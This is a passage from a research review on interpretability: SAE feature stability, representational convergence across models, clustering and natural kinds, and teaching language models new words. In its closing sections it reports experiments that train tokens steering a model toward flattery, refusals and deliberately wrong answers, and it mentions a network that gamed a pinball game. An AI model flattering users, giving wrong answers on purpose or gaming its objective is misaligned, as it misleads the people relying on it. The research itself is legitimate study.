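*A Realism-Based Approach to the Evolution of Biomedical Ontologies* (2006), by Smith and Werner Ceusters, applies this view to missing terms. Leaving out a term is justified unless a corresponding universal exists and is relevant to the vocabulary's purpose. By this rule, a bird vocabulary meant to cover tails should include growth bars but not moiré. An unmatched feature is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself justify a new term. Smith and Ceusters also ask vocabulary makers to record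 whether each revision reflects a change in the world, in scientific understanding or in what is considered relevant, or corrects a mistake.

Cimino replied in *In Defense of the Desiderata* (2006) that medical vocabularies need both concepts and universals. These vocabularies are meant to preserve what clinicians know about a patient, and clinicians often have to record something before anyone knows what it is. On this view, the mapper could add "faint regular tail bands" right away, defined by what people can see in the photographs, and decide later whether it refers to a real attribute of birds. A realist can answer that such a record already refers to something real, the observation, and that the vocabulary should keep observations separate from the things observed. The realist could then accept the provisional term if it is listed as a description of photographs rather than an attribute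 of birds.

Gary Merrill's *Ontological Realism: Methodology or Misdirection?* (2010) makes a more basic criticism, that Smith and Ceusters confuse the belief that science studies a world independent of our minds with the belief that universals exist. Merrill argued that believing in universals does not help anyone build a better vocabulary. Smith and Ceusters answered that they were proposing a working method, in which vocabulary makers rely on the best current science and expect to revise their terms. This answer makes the method more reasonable, but it also supports part of Merrill's point, because vocabulary makers would then choose terms based on the science. For feature 902, both sides would want the same tests and would differ mainly over what to enter in the vocabulary before the results are in.

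### Useful features that may be artefacts

Buckner argues that predicting well on new data is not enough to show that a feature is real. The argument starts from a 2019 study in which Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on adversarial examples. These networks still classified ordinary photographs well. Removing the features that make networks vulnerable to adversarial examples made the networks harder to fool but less accurate, so some of these features are useful even though people can't see them.

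A predictive pattern can still be an *artefact*, something created by the process of recording or analysing the data. Lens flare shows where the light source is, but it isn't an object in the scene. Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably brought on a migraine aura during bicycle rides. The aura was a perfect sign of being in that forest on a sunny day, but it wasn't a property of the forest.

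The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical example. The sum

$$S_n(x) = \frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1}$$

approximates a signal that jumps from −1 to 1 at *x* = 0. Just after the jump, the sum rises to about 1.18 before it settles near 1. Adding more waves moves this peak closer to the jump but doesn't remove it. The peak is an excellent guide to where the jump is and a bad guide to the height of the signal. SAEs produce distortions of their own, such as feature absorption.

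Testing on new photographs from the same collection can't expose an artefact that affects the whole collection. Buckner therefore proposes looking for the cause of a feature, checking whether it persists across different methods, and testing whether people can use it to change anything. Applied to feature 902, the first two suggest these tests:

| Possible source | Test | Result that would point to this source |
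|---|---|---|
| The photographs | Photograph the same birds with other cameras | The bands disappear and the feature is inactive |
| The network | Train the network again with other settings | The new network has no similar feature |
| The SAE | Train other SAEs on the same network | The feature vanishes or breaks up |
| A gap in the vocabulary | Show the pictures to ornithologists | They agree on an existing name |

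These results are evidence but not proof. A second network may represent the same information in a different form, and ornithologists may agree on the wrong name. Buckner also points out that checking several methods helps only if they differ in whatever causes the artefact. For example, ten networks trained on the same photographs could all learn the same moiré pattern.

Whether a feature counts as an artefact depends on what people want from the data, as Buckner acknowledges. The director J. J. Abrams filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares on purpose, so in that film they are part of the intended image. A feature also isn't an artefact just because people can't see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour-detecting cell and see contrasts in plumage that looks dull to us, and those contrasts can matter in a mating display.

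A feature can be a good sign of something real even if people can't change anything else by altering it. Painting over a bird's growth bars would not make the bird any older, just as hiding a rash doesn't cure measles. A fairer test of control would alter the common cause. If changing how the feathers grow also changes the bars, the feature is tracking something about the bird. Buckner concedes that some sciences may have to settle for less than control and show only that a pattern holds up in many situations.

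### Success through features people cannot see

Even if feature 902 passes all these tests, it may stand for something that nobody understands. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, names this problem after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. Some networks succeed in a similar way. One learned to play a pinball video game by nudging the table so that the ball kept rolling over a high-scoring switch, which would fail on a real machine. An "actually smart Hans" would instead succeed through features that hold up on new data but that people can't recognise, so scientists would have good predictions without knowing why they work.

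Boge supports this possibility with two studies from physics. Iten and colleagues trained a network called SciNet to predict a pendulum's motion after passing the data through only three internal units. One unit came to track the damping and another the spring constant, although the network had been given neither quantity. The third unit was barely active.

Chang and colleagues used a network to detect an invented particle in simulated collisions. They then weighted each collision by 1/*h*(*m*), where *h*(*m*) is the height of the histogram at its mass *m*, so that mass no longer distinguished the particle from the background. In one version of the simulation, the network could then only guess. In the other, it did better than guessing until they also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles scattered. A mapper could similarly reweight the bird photographs so that young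 birds are equally common in every species. If the bands then stopped helping, their value probably came from the bird's age.

All these checks require someone to have a candidate in mind. As Boge notes, SciNet's units were easy to interpret because physicists already knew which quantities to plot them against. If a unit had represented an unknown quantity, they would have seen only a number that rises and falls.

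Boge calls these units *functional concept proxies* rather than concepts. A functional concept proxy is a part of a network that functions as a concept on certain tasks and fails on others. A concept can combine with other concepts and apply to things that are not present, whereas the particle network had no understanding of particles or collisions. This distinction matters for naming because Feature 902 could be an unreliable proxy for a real category, in which case the category's definition should come from research on birds and not from the feature's cutoff.

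Boge's doubts about "alien concepts" rest on the same distinction. A small change to an image can make a network classify it completely differently. If a police officer failed to recognise a wanted man because of a little make-up, we would suspect a problem with the officer before we credited him with alien concepts. This comparison is limited because we judge which changes are small by how they look to humans. A bird would be right to react to a change in a colour that only birds can see, even though we would see no change at all. Networks trained to resist one kind of altered image still fail on other kinds, and heavy simulated snow doesn't always cause more errors than light snow. These findings are better evidence for Boge's doubts, because they look more like signs of instability than of sharper sight.

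Boge also expected that networks couldn't explain their discoveries, because their verbal reasoning would often be nonsense. Boge was judging from the language models of 2022, and current models explain themselves far better, though not always correctly. People can also learn some unfamiliar patterns from examples, as the grandmasters did from AlphaZero. Boge accepts that such help is possible but doubts it would be enough if a science needed many new concepts at once.

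### Whether clustering finds kinds or creates them

Like SAEs, clustering algorithms learn without labels, sorting data into groups by similarity. According to Mollema (2024), in *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*, David Watson claimed that we learn to identify natural kinds through clustering algorithms "or something very much like them". If Watson is right, there would be fairly good reason to count a feature like 902 as a natural kind.

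Tom Sterkenburg objected that the important work happens before the algorithm starts, when someone decides how to measure similarity. Four invented birds show how much this decision matters:

| Bird | Band strength | Wing length |
|---|---|---|
| Young, species 1 | 0.9 | 10.0 cm |
| Adult, species 1 | 0.1 | 10.0 cm |
| Young, species 2 | 0.9 | 10.5 cm |
| Adult, species 2 | 0.1 | 10.5 cm |

A common algorithm, *k*-means, divides the birds into *k* groups to minimize the total squared distance between each bird and its group's average. With two groups and wings measured in centimetres, sorting by age gives a total of 0.25 and sorting by species gives 0.64, so the algorithm separates young birds from adults. With the same wings measured in millimetres, the totals are 25 for age and 0.64 for species, so it separates the species.

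Sterkenburg also cited a proof by Jon Kleinberg (2002) that no clustering method can meet three reasonable conditions at once. First, multiplying all distances by the same number should not change the groups. Second, every possible grouping should result from some set of distances. Third, moving the members of each group closer together and the groups further apart should not change which items are grouped together.

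Watson (2023) responds in *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg's Commentary* that choices such as the distance measure are part of the clustering algorithm, since little would remain of it without them. Watson adds that researchers can test whether groups are stable and whether they reappear in new data. Watson now makes the more modest claim that clustering, or something like it, is an essential part of any attempt to identify natural kinds.

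Mollema disagrees with both. Whether a group is a natural kind is an empirical question, so a proof that no algorithm is ideal doesn't show that none can help. But the phrase "or something very much like them" makes Watson's claim too easy to satisfy, and human groupings are a poor model for natural kinds. For example, people call many liquids "water" that contain much besides H₂O. Mollema would therefore drop the word "natural" and say only that clustering identifies kinds.

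This argument works against everyday categories, but scientists usually go on to test their clusters against other data. Cancer researchers, for example, group tumours by gene activity and then compare how long the patients in each group survive. Because the clustering doesn't use survival times, a clear difference in survival is independent evidence for the groups. Sterkenburg could fairly reply that this evidence comes from the comparison rather than the clustering, but the clustering still suggested which groups to compare. An SAE can likewise suggest feature 902 as a category to test, with the expert's judgement of age as the independent evidence.

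### Matching the feature to the new term

If the tests favour growth bars and the curators add the term, a mapper can then apply Freiesleben's two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The mapper couldn't apply them earlier because both need a concept to compare the part with. The feature has to be active when growth bars are present, and removing it has to remove what growth bars contribute to the prediction. The 20 predictions that changed earlier are only suggestive. A proper test would check whether removing the feature makes the classifier confuse young birds with similar adults while it does as well as before on everything else.

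Freiesleben doubts that single units often pass such a test. In one image network, as many as 37 units matched "airplane", and other researchers found that discouraging units from specialising in one class could improve performance. Much of this evidence concerns individual neurons rather than SAE features. If many units carry the same information, removing one will have little effect even when all of them represent the concept. This redundancy is a reason to test groups of features, but it also supports Freiesleben's view that no single feature stores the concept.

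Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, is more optimistic about finding concepts in networks but describes two ways to go wrong. The first is the "bad lot" problem, in which the best explanation on a list is still false because the list lacks the true one. Adding "growth bar" improves the list but leaves it incomplete. The second comes from Quine's argument that the same evidence can fit several meanings. When a person sees a plane, for example, a network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

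Räz recommends combining several methods and using synthetic data. For feature 902, someone could make pictures of growth bars without moiré, moiré without growth bars, and fine stripes on a curtain. If the feature is active on all three, it is a broader match for "growth bar" and a closer match for "fine regular stripes". The new term would still belong in the vocabulary, because the case for it is based on the birds' age and feathers.

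## Checking whether different models arrive at the same categories

So far, feature 902 comes from one SAE trained on one bird classifier. If a different network also had a feature for faint, evenly spaced tail bands, the first one would be less likely to be an accident. Bayes' rule shows how much less likely. For new networks trained independently,

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before}\times\prod_i \frac{P(\text{network } i \text{ has the feature}\mid\text{growth bars})}{P(\text{network } i \text{ has the feature}\mid\text{alternative})}.$$

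Suppose a new network develops such a feature 70 percent of the time if the bands are growth bars, and 7 percent of the time if the original feature was an accident. Finding it in one new network multiplies the odds that the bands are growth bars by 10, and finding it in three multiplies them by 1,000.

If the alternative explanation is moiré, the same finding may not favor either explanation. Networks trained on the same photographs are all exposed to the same false stripes, so the probability of the finding could be 70 percent under both explanations. The likelihood ratio for each network is then 1, and even a thousand networks would leave the odds unchanged.

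Models often share labels and a training objective as well as photographs. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) add in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that researchers tend to build systems that mimic people and suit the available hardware. Buckner's condition for combining methods therefore applies to models too, so the models being compared should differ in whatever could have produced the feature by mistake.

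The kind of agreement also matters, because models can agree in one way and differ in others. They may represent the same pictures as similar overall, share the same individual features, or represent pictures as similar when people see them as similar.

### Two hypotheses about convergence

The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, makes three claims. The first is that parts of the world can be summarized compactly while keeping nearly everything relevant to predicting what happens elsewhere. For example, a gas has a vast number of molecules, but its temperature, volume and amount are enough to predict how hard it pushes on a piston. The second claim is that people's everyday concepts are largely such summaries, and the third is that a wide variety of learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones.

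Wentworth and David Lorell later gave two conditions for a summary of this kind. Once we know the summary, each part of the system should give almost no further information about the others, and we should be able to work out the summary even if any one part is missing. "These tail feathers grew at the same time" comes close to meeting both conditions. It explains why the bars on one feather line up with those on the next, and an ornithologist can still see it if one feather is missing. A description of the fine pattern and sensor grid that produce moiré also comes close, because these two things explain all the stripes. The conditions therefore identify useful summaries of the data, which may include facts about the camera.

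Huh and colleagues make the related claim that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". They expect this even of networks trained on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text. They give three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks favour simple solutions.

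They also prove convergence in an idealised world where every event has exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share either. A model that learns whether two observations tend to occur close together ends up with the similarities

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c,$$

where *f* gives the model's vector for an observation, *P*(*x*ₐ, *x*_b) is the probability that the two occur close together and *c* is a constant. Pictures and captions correspond one to one, so these probabilities are the same for both, and a vision model and a language model learn the same similarities.

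Real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues concede that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models' representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation, arguing that representations can't converge to the supposed endpoint because it isn't itself a representation. Someone mapping a model's concepts can leave that dispute open, because the practical question is how much models agree and on what.

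### Agreement in overall geometry

Huh and colleagues measure agreement by *mutual nearest neighbours*. For each of *n* pictures with captions, they find the *k* pictures that the vision model places closest and the *k* captions that the language model places closest. The score is the average share that the two lists have in common:

$$s = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

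*N*ₖᴬ(*i*) is the list of item *i*'s *k* nearest neighbours in model A. On 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with *k* = 10, better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, which means that on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours were the same. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates poor agreement or strong agreement with some noise.

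Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Wider layers raise the score expected by chance, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best. To correct for both, they shuffled which caption belonged to which picture, repeated the whole comparison, and counted only the part of the real score above a cutoff τ that 95 percent of the shuffled scores fall below:

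$$s_{\text{calibrated}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Gröger and colleagues then checked how strongly each score correlated with the language models' ability. For centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For mutual neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

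The size of the test collection also matters. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the neighbour test with up to 15 million candidates. A vision model and a language model scored 0.135 for ten neighbours with 1,024 candidates, but only 0.008 with 15 million. Given a photograph of a car, the vision model might now find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The small collection contained no such close matches, so both models returned the same rough one.

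Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the extra candidates alone don't explain the drop. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1 percent of all candidates, so that it grew with the collection, agreement between vision and language models stayed level. The models therefore share broad groupings much more than fine ones. Longer captions raised agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words.

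Koepke and colleagues also tested the prediction that agreement will keep rising as language models improve. Among 55 models, the newer ones did not follow the earlier trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, though the trend partly continued on two older language tests.

Two later papers disagree about how far the agreement extends. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, linked the items in each model with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects them all. Models shared many of these connections, and stronger models shared more, which suggests that they agree on structure beyond small neighbourhoods. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88 percent of the shared connections join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the test mostly repeats the local one.

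Shi and colleagues also question the correction that removed the global trend. For one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. They attribute this reversal to picking the best pair of layers, because the trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers. It is therefore still an open question whether models converge in their overall geometry.

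These studies provide little evidence about feature 902. Two networks can place birds near birds and cars near cars without either having a feature for tail bands. The feature also draws a fine distinction within a class, where agreement between vision and language models is weakest. Two vision models would be more likely to agree on it, but they are also more likely to have been trained on the same photographs.

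### How many individual features recur

The easiest comparison is between two SAEs trained identically except for the *seed*, the random numbers from which training starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two such SAEs one to one so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. SAEs trained on Pythia 160M shared 42 percent of their features, while SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30 percent.

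Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features were easy to label. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted its activity well, but the feature matched to it in a second SAE was almost unrelated. Features that recurred in more SAEs had better labels on average, but a clear label doesn't guarantee that a feature will recur.

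Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappears:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a feature similar to } i}{95}.$$

The average was about 0.75. About 52 percent of the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but they come from a different model and smaller dictionaries, and a match required only similar decoder directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, says that often fewer than half of the features stay the same, and asks researchers to report stability whenever they evaluate an SAE.

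The features that seldom reappeared were active less often and mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many of them as of the stable features, to make up for their rarity, and this still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Their labels also described fragments of words more often, with "substring" appearing in 39 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for stable features. Switching off feature 902 changes a third of the predictions, so it doesn't resemble a typical unstable feature. This comparison is only a hint, because the findings are averages over thousands of features in a language model.

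A feature that doesn't reappear may still correspond to something in the model. The unstable features of different SAEs lay largely in the same region of activation space, but each SAE divided that region along different directions. In an artificial test, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 known features in a single plane. SAEs found the plane, but the individual features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The same could happen to the circle of weekdays in Llama 3.1, which SAEs can divide in many ways.

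They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable features disappeared, although automatic labels could still score well, as they had for Heap and colleagues' random models. Checking whether features recur across seeds can therefore reveal a failure even when label scores are high. Mistakes that the trained model itself has learned would still go undetected, because every SAE in the comparison uses the same activations.

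Changing the SAE's training texts is a harder test. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) reports this test on two large embedding models, for example with one SAE trained on texts derived from Wikipedia and another on texts from elsewhere. Between 26 and 59 percent of the features matched. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the median was 1 percent. Each comparison used a single embedding model, so the matches show that the SAEs found similar directions in that model but don't show that different models share them.

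Peng and colleagues also offer a reason why a real feature might be missing. They assume that a model has a fixed set of true features and prove, under conditions on the data, that an SAE with *m* features recovers feature *i* if

$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m} p_j.$$

Here *p*ᵢ is how often feature *i* occurs, the sum adds the frequencies of all but the *m* most common features, and *C* is a constant. An SAE learns common features first and may need a larger dictionary to learn rare ones. Feature 902 is active on 1.2 percent of the photographs, so its absence from a small SAE would be weak evidence against it.

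Evidence from separately trained models is more limited. Huh and colleagues cite the "Rosetta neurons" that Amil Dravid and colleagues reported in 2023, which respond to the same visual patterns in several vision models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a single SAE that serves several language models. On the same text, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features, even when the SAE had not been trained on one of them. This shows that one SAE can describe several models. But because adapters first translate each model's activations into a shared space, it doesn't show whether separate SAEs would have found the same features.

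### Agreement with people

The similarities that models represent sometimes match those that people perceive. Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that language models trained only on text arrange colours much as people see them. They got roughly the same arrangement by counting how often colours occur near each other in photographs. But both sources depend on human vision, because people who see colours wrote the text and cameras imitate the three colour channels of the human eye. Birds have an extra type of colour-detecting cell, so they would arrange some colours differently.

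Psychologists often measure perceived similarity with an odd-one-out task, in which people see three objects and pick the one least like the others. A model's choice is the object left over after pairing the two it represents as most similar. In 2023, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the choices of many vision models with those of people. Larger models matched people essentially no better than smaller ones, while the training data and objective made much more difference. The models represented food and animals well but did poorly on distinctions involving royalty or sport. Models can therefore become more like one another as they get larger without becoming more like people.

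A 2025 study by Florian Mahner and colleagues looked for the properties behind such choices and found that an image network relied more on visual properties, while people relied more on what the objects were. In the same year, Changde Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about 1,854 objects from a language model and a model that also accepts pictures. The properties behind these choices were largely interpretable and grouped objects much as people do. Such models were trained on a huge amount of human writing about objects, so this agreement may come from human descriptions.

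Human agreement is also the wrong test for some features. Most people wouldn't sort birds by growth bars, even though the bars are real. Ornithologists are better judges, but they should compare the birds without knowing which ones activated the feature.

### Testing one feature

Before repeating any training, the mapper has to decide what counts as finding feature 902 again. Cosine similarity works only when both SAEs use the same layer of the same network. For two different networks, the mapper can compare which of the same 5,000 photographs activate each feature. Suppose a candidate feature in the new network is active on 55 photographs, 44 of which also activate feature 902. Its F1 with feature 902 is 0.77. If the new SAE had 8,192 features, each active on 55 random photographs, the best match would usually share only 5 or 6 photographs with feature 902.

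The mapper should also change one thing at a time, which the comparison of Geneformer with scGPT did not do.

1. Retrain the SAE on the same activations with, say, ten new seeds. If a similar feature appears in nine of them, feature 902 is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, although ten runs are too few to tell a true rate of 60 percent from one of 95 percent. If it appears in none, the mapper should check whether a few of the new features together reproduce its direction. If they do, the SAEs have probably divided the same region differently, and the mapper should record a group. If they don't, and a larger dictionary doesn't help, there is little reason to name the feature.

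2. Change the network, first with a new seed and then with a different design and objective, such as training without species labels. If the feature appears only in networks with species labels, it may be a cue for telling those particular species apart. If it also appears without them, something in the photographs themselves favours it. If no single feature matches, a simple classifier can test whether the new network's activations still predict when feature 902 is active. Success would mean that the network has the information in another form.

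3. Change the data by training a network on photographs from other places, years and cameras, with none from the first collection. The mapper then runs both networks on a third collection. A match makes an accident of the first collection less likely, but it doesn't yet rule out moiré, because all digital cameras have a regular sensor grid. Moiré changes with the spacing of that grid and the distance to the bird, whereas growth bars stay the same width on the feather. So the mapper should also photograph some of the same birds at several distances. If the new network has no such feature, the mapper should first check whether its training photographs include enough young birds with visible tails.

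4. Look again at the photographs that activate each new version, including weak activations. Two features can respond to mostly the same birds for different reasons. One may detect the tail bands and the other the loose body feathers of a young bird. Covering the tail in the pictures would separate them, since only the first feature should fall silent. In that case the networks disagree about the feature but agree about the category, and the term to consider for the vocabulary is "young bird" rather than "banded tail".

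## Extending the human vocabulary with machine concepts

The bird vocabulary lacked "growth bar", but ornithologists already had the term, so curators would only have to add it. If a feature passes the same tests and no expert has a word for it, someone has to coin a neologism and teach people its meaning. Hewitt and colleagues argue that understanding AI will often require this. They treat interpretability as a communication problem in which people need words for machine concepts and models need words for human ones.

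They expect good neologisms to have a useful level of abstraction. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would almost never be useful, while "thing" applies to everything and conveys little. A good word also combines with others, as "house" does in "houseboat".

Hewitt and colleagues concede that having a word for a concept doesn't mean understanding it. They think people can learn only concepts slightly beyond what they already know.

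### Three rival views

Some researchers expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close as models grow. Hewitt and colleagues reply that people still can't explain why a meaningless change to a prompt can transform a model's answer, and that superhuman systems will widen the gap. Neither point is decisive, because sensitivity to meaningless changes may be a sign of instability, as Boge suspects, and a system can be superhuman without new concepts. A chess engine, for example, may win by applying familiar ideas to far more positions than a person can examine. AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between its activations and human chess concepts.

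The evidence for convergence is also weak, since larger vision models matched human judgements of similarity barely better than smaller ones. Both sides may be partly right, because more training on human writing can reduce the number of human concepts a model lacks, while new abilities add concepts that only the model has.

Another view is that existing words are enough, because people can combine them to describe anything new. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a description may always be possible but object that it would be cumbersome, like describing a house every time one wants to mention it. Their objection is about convenience, not about what people can express. If a description takes 40 words and people need it 50 times, repeating it takes 2,000 words, while defining a one-word term and using it 50 times takes about 90. That is a good reason to coin a term for a concept people need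 often, but they can still define the term in existing words.

It is harder to tell whether the best description in existing words leaves something out, but chess offers a partial test. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked eight language models why the engine Stockfish prefers one move to another. The models had to answer with motifs, which are conditions that a short program can check, such as "Black has a pawn on d6". A good motif is true of positions that keep the advantage. It is false of positions after the weaker move, and of similar positions where a later mistake has lost the advantage. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across these three groups.

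The models averaged between 3 and 17 percent. Press and Golubev then had each model build a library of motifs by testing its proposals on 200,000 positions, and the averages rose to between 17 and 30 percent. The library motifs still used ordinary chess ideas, such as passed pawns or a pair of bishops, sometimes several at once. Much of the improvement therefore came from better combinations of existing concepts. Choosing the best motif for each position using the known answers raised the score to 66 percent. Some of that increase is luck, but the remaining failures evidently came in part from choosing the wrong motif, so they don't prove that chess needs new concepts.

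Other researchers train a language model to put another model's activations into words. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. Because the word never appears in the text, the describing model is less likely to be simply reconstructing nearby text, which is a common objection to such methods. It could still have inferred the word from the hints. The test also used concepts that already have names, so it provides little evidence about concepts that have none.

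The third rival view is that a complete map of a model's features and circuits would make it understandable. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that such a map is feasible for large models. They add that biologists have mapped all the neural connections of *C. elegans* and still don't properly understand how the worm works. Neural networks are a stronger example, because researchers know every weight exactly and can rerun the network at will. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that even this access has not produced understanding.

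However, defenders of the map want it to include what each part does, which requires descriptions or names. The map and the new words therefore complement each other. An auditor looking for signs of deception needs to know that nothing important is missing, and a few useful new words can't establish that.

### Teaching a language model a new word

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, add a token to this table and train only its embedding:

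1. Add a token that occurs in no existing text, and copy its starting embedding from a neutral word such as "accurate" or "single".
2. Take ordinary questions and add "Give me a … answer" to each, with the new token in the gap.
3. Pair each question with a chosen answer that shows the concept, such as a one-sentence answer, and a rejected answer in the model's usual style.
4. Adjust the new embedding until the chosen answers become more likely, keeping every other number in the model fixed.

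Let *r*(*y*) be the change in the logarithm of answer *y*'s probability since training began. With *y*⁺ for the chosen answer and *y*⁻ for the rejected one, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y^+)-r(y^-)]\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(\beta\,r(y^+)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the changes count. At the start both changes are zero and the loss is 1.39. With β = 0.2, raising the chosen answer's log-probability by 10 and lowering the rejected one's by 10 reduces the loss to 0.15. The second term is there because the first looks only at the difference. If the chosen answer fell by 10 and the rejected one by 30, the first term would be just as small, but the second would push the loss up to 2.15.

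For a model with embeddings of 4,096 numbers, this method trains only 4,096 numbers. The model also behaves exactly as before whenever the new token is absent, which fine-tuning the whole model would not guarantee.

Hewitt and colleagues tested seven concepts on Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from 2025. They measured how much of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training answers the new token closed:

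$$\frac{\text{score with the token} - \text{usual score}}{\text{score of the training answers} - \text{usual score}}.$$

Gemma's answers averaged 787 words normally and 55 with the token. The short training answers averaged 90, so the token closed 105 percent of the gap between Gemma's usual length and the training length. The other columns of the table show results with Gemma's own explanations of the token in its place.

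| Concept | New token | Long description | Best single word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

### Asking the model what the word means

To get these explanations, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma either to list synonyms for the new token or to answer twelve open questions about it. They call the answers *self-verbalizations*. Gemma had been given only examples of each concept, but it described the token for wrong answers as referring to responses that lack coherent content, "like a digital shrug". A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then condensed the twelve answers into one long description.

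A model may invent its account of itself, so Hewitt and colleagues check it with a *plug-in test*. They put the description or synonym into the prompt in place of the token and measure whether it changes the answers in the same way. The long descriptions closed 83 percent of the gap on average, compared with 92 percent for the tokens.

This test has two weaknesses. First, the questions included the token in its usual phrase, so Gemma's answers could show the behaviour as well as describe it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini picked up the frequent use of "like" from the answers themselves, and it could have done the same for other concepts. Second, a description can pass without having the right meaning. The description for wrong answers included instructions to give random words or strings of characters. It scored 127 percent because nonsense is wrong, but wrong answers can also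 be clear and plausible.

Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a token that stood for one-sentence answers. The request "Give me a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms* because they affect models in ways people wouldn't expect from their meaning.

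Not every odd word shortens the answers. "Record", another suggested synonym, closed none of the gap, while "statement" closed 86 percent. The starting embeddings may explain some of the suggested synonyms. The token for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The token for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and Gemma generated "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These are ordinary synonyms of the starting words, so they may reveal little about what the tokens learned. Repeating the training from several starting words would show which synonyms persist.

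### Human concepts and machine concepts as new words

People chose all seven concepts and already had words for them, so the results show that a model can learn a new word for a human concept. An earlier experiment by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim taught Gemma a new token for "diverse". Without the token, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7 when it had to guess a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including a randomly chosen number. The token greatly increased that chance.

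For such concepts, plain words often work as well as new tokens. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained two tokens for the language model Mistral 7B. They compared each token with the written instruction they had used to produce its training answers. For short answers, the token closed 95.5 percent of the gap and the instruction 94.8 percent. For answers suited to children, the token closed 69.2 percent and the instruction 85.7 percent.

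Together, the two tokens closed only 23.4 percent of the gap for children's answers. This counts against the idea that new words combine freely, although Hewitt and colleagues had more success with combinations, especially after training with more varied prompts. Mistral also invented words while describing the children's token, including "poornessily". Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to produce the token itself, which the model had been trained only to read. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) later trained tokens that a model can also produce, and used them to limit unwanted behaviour.

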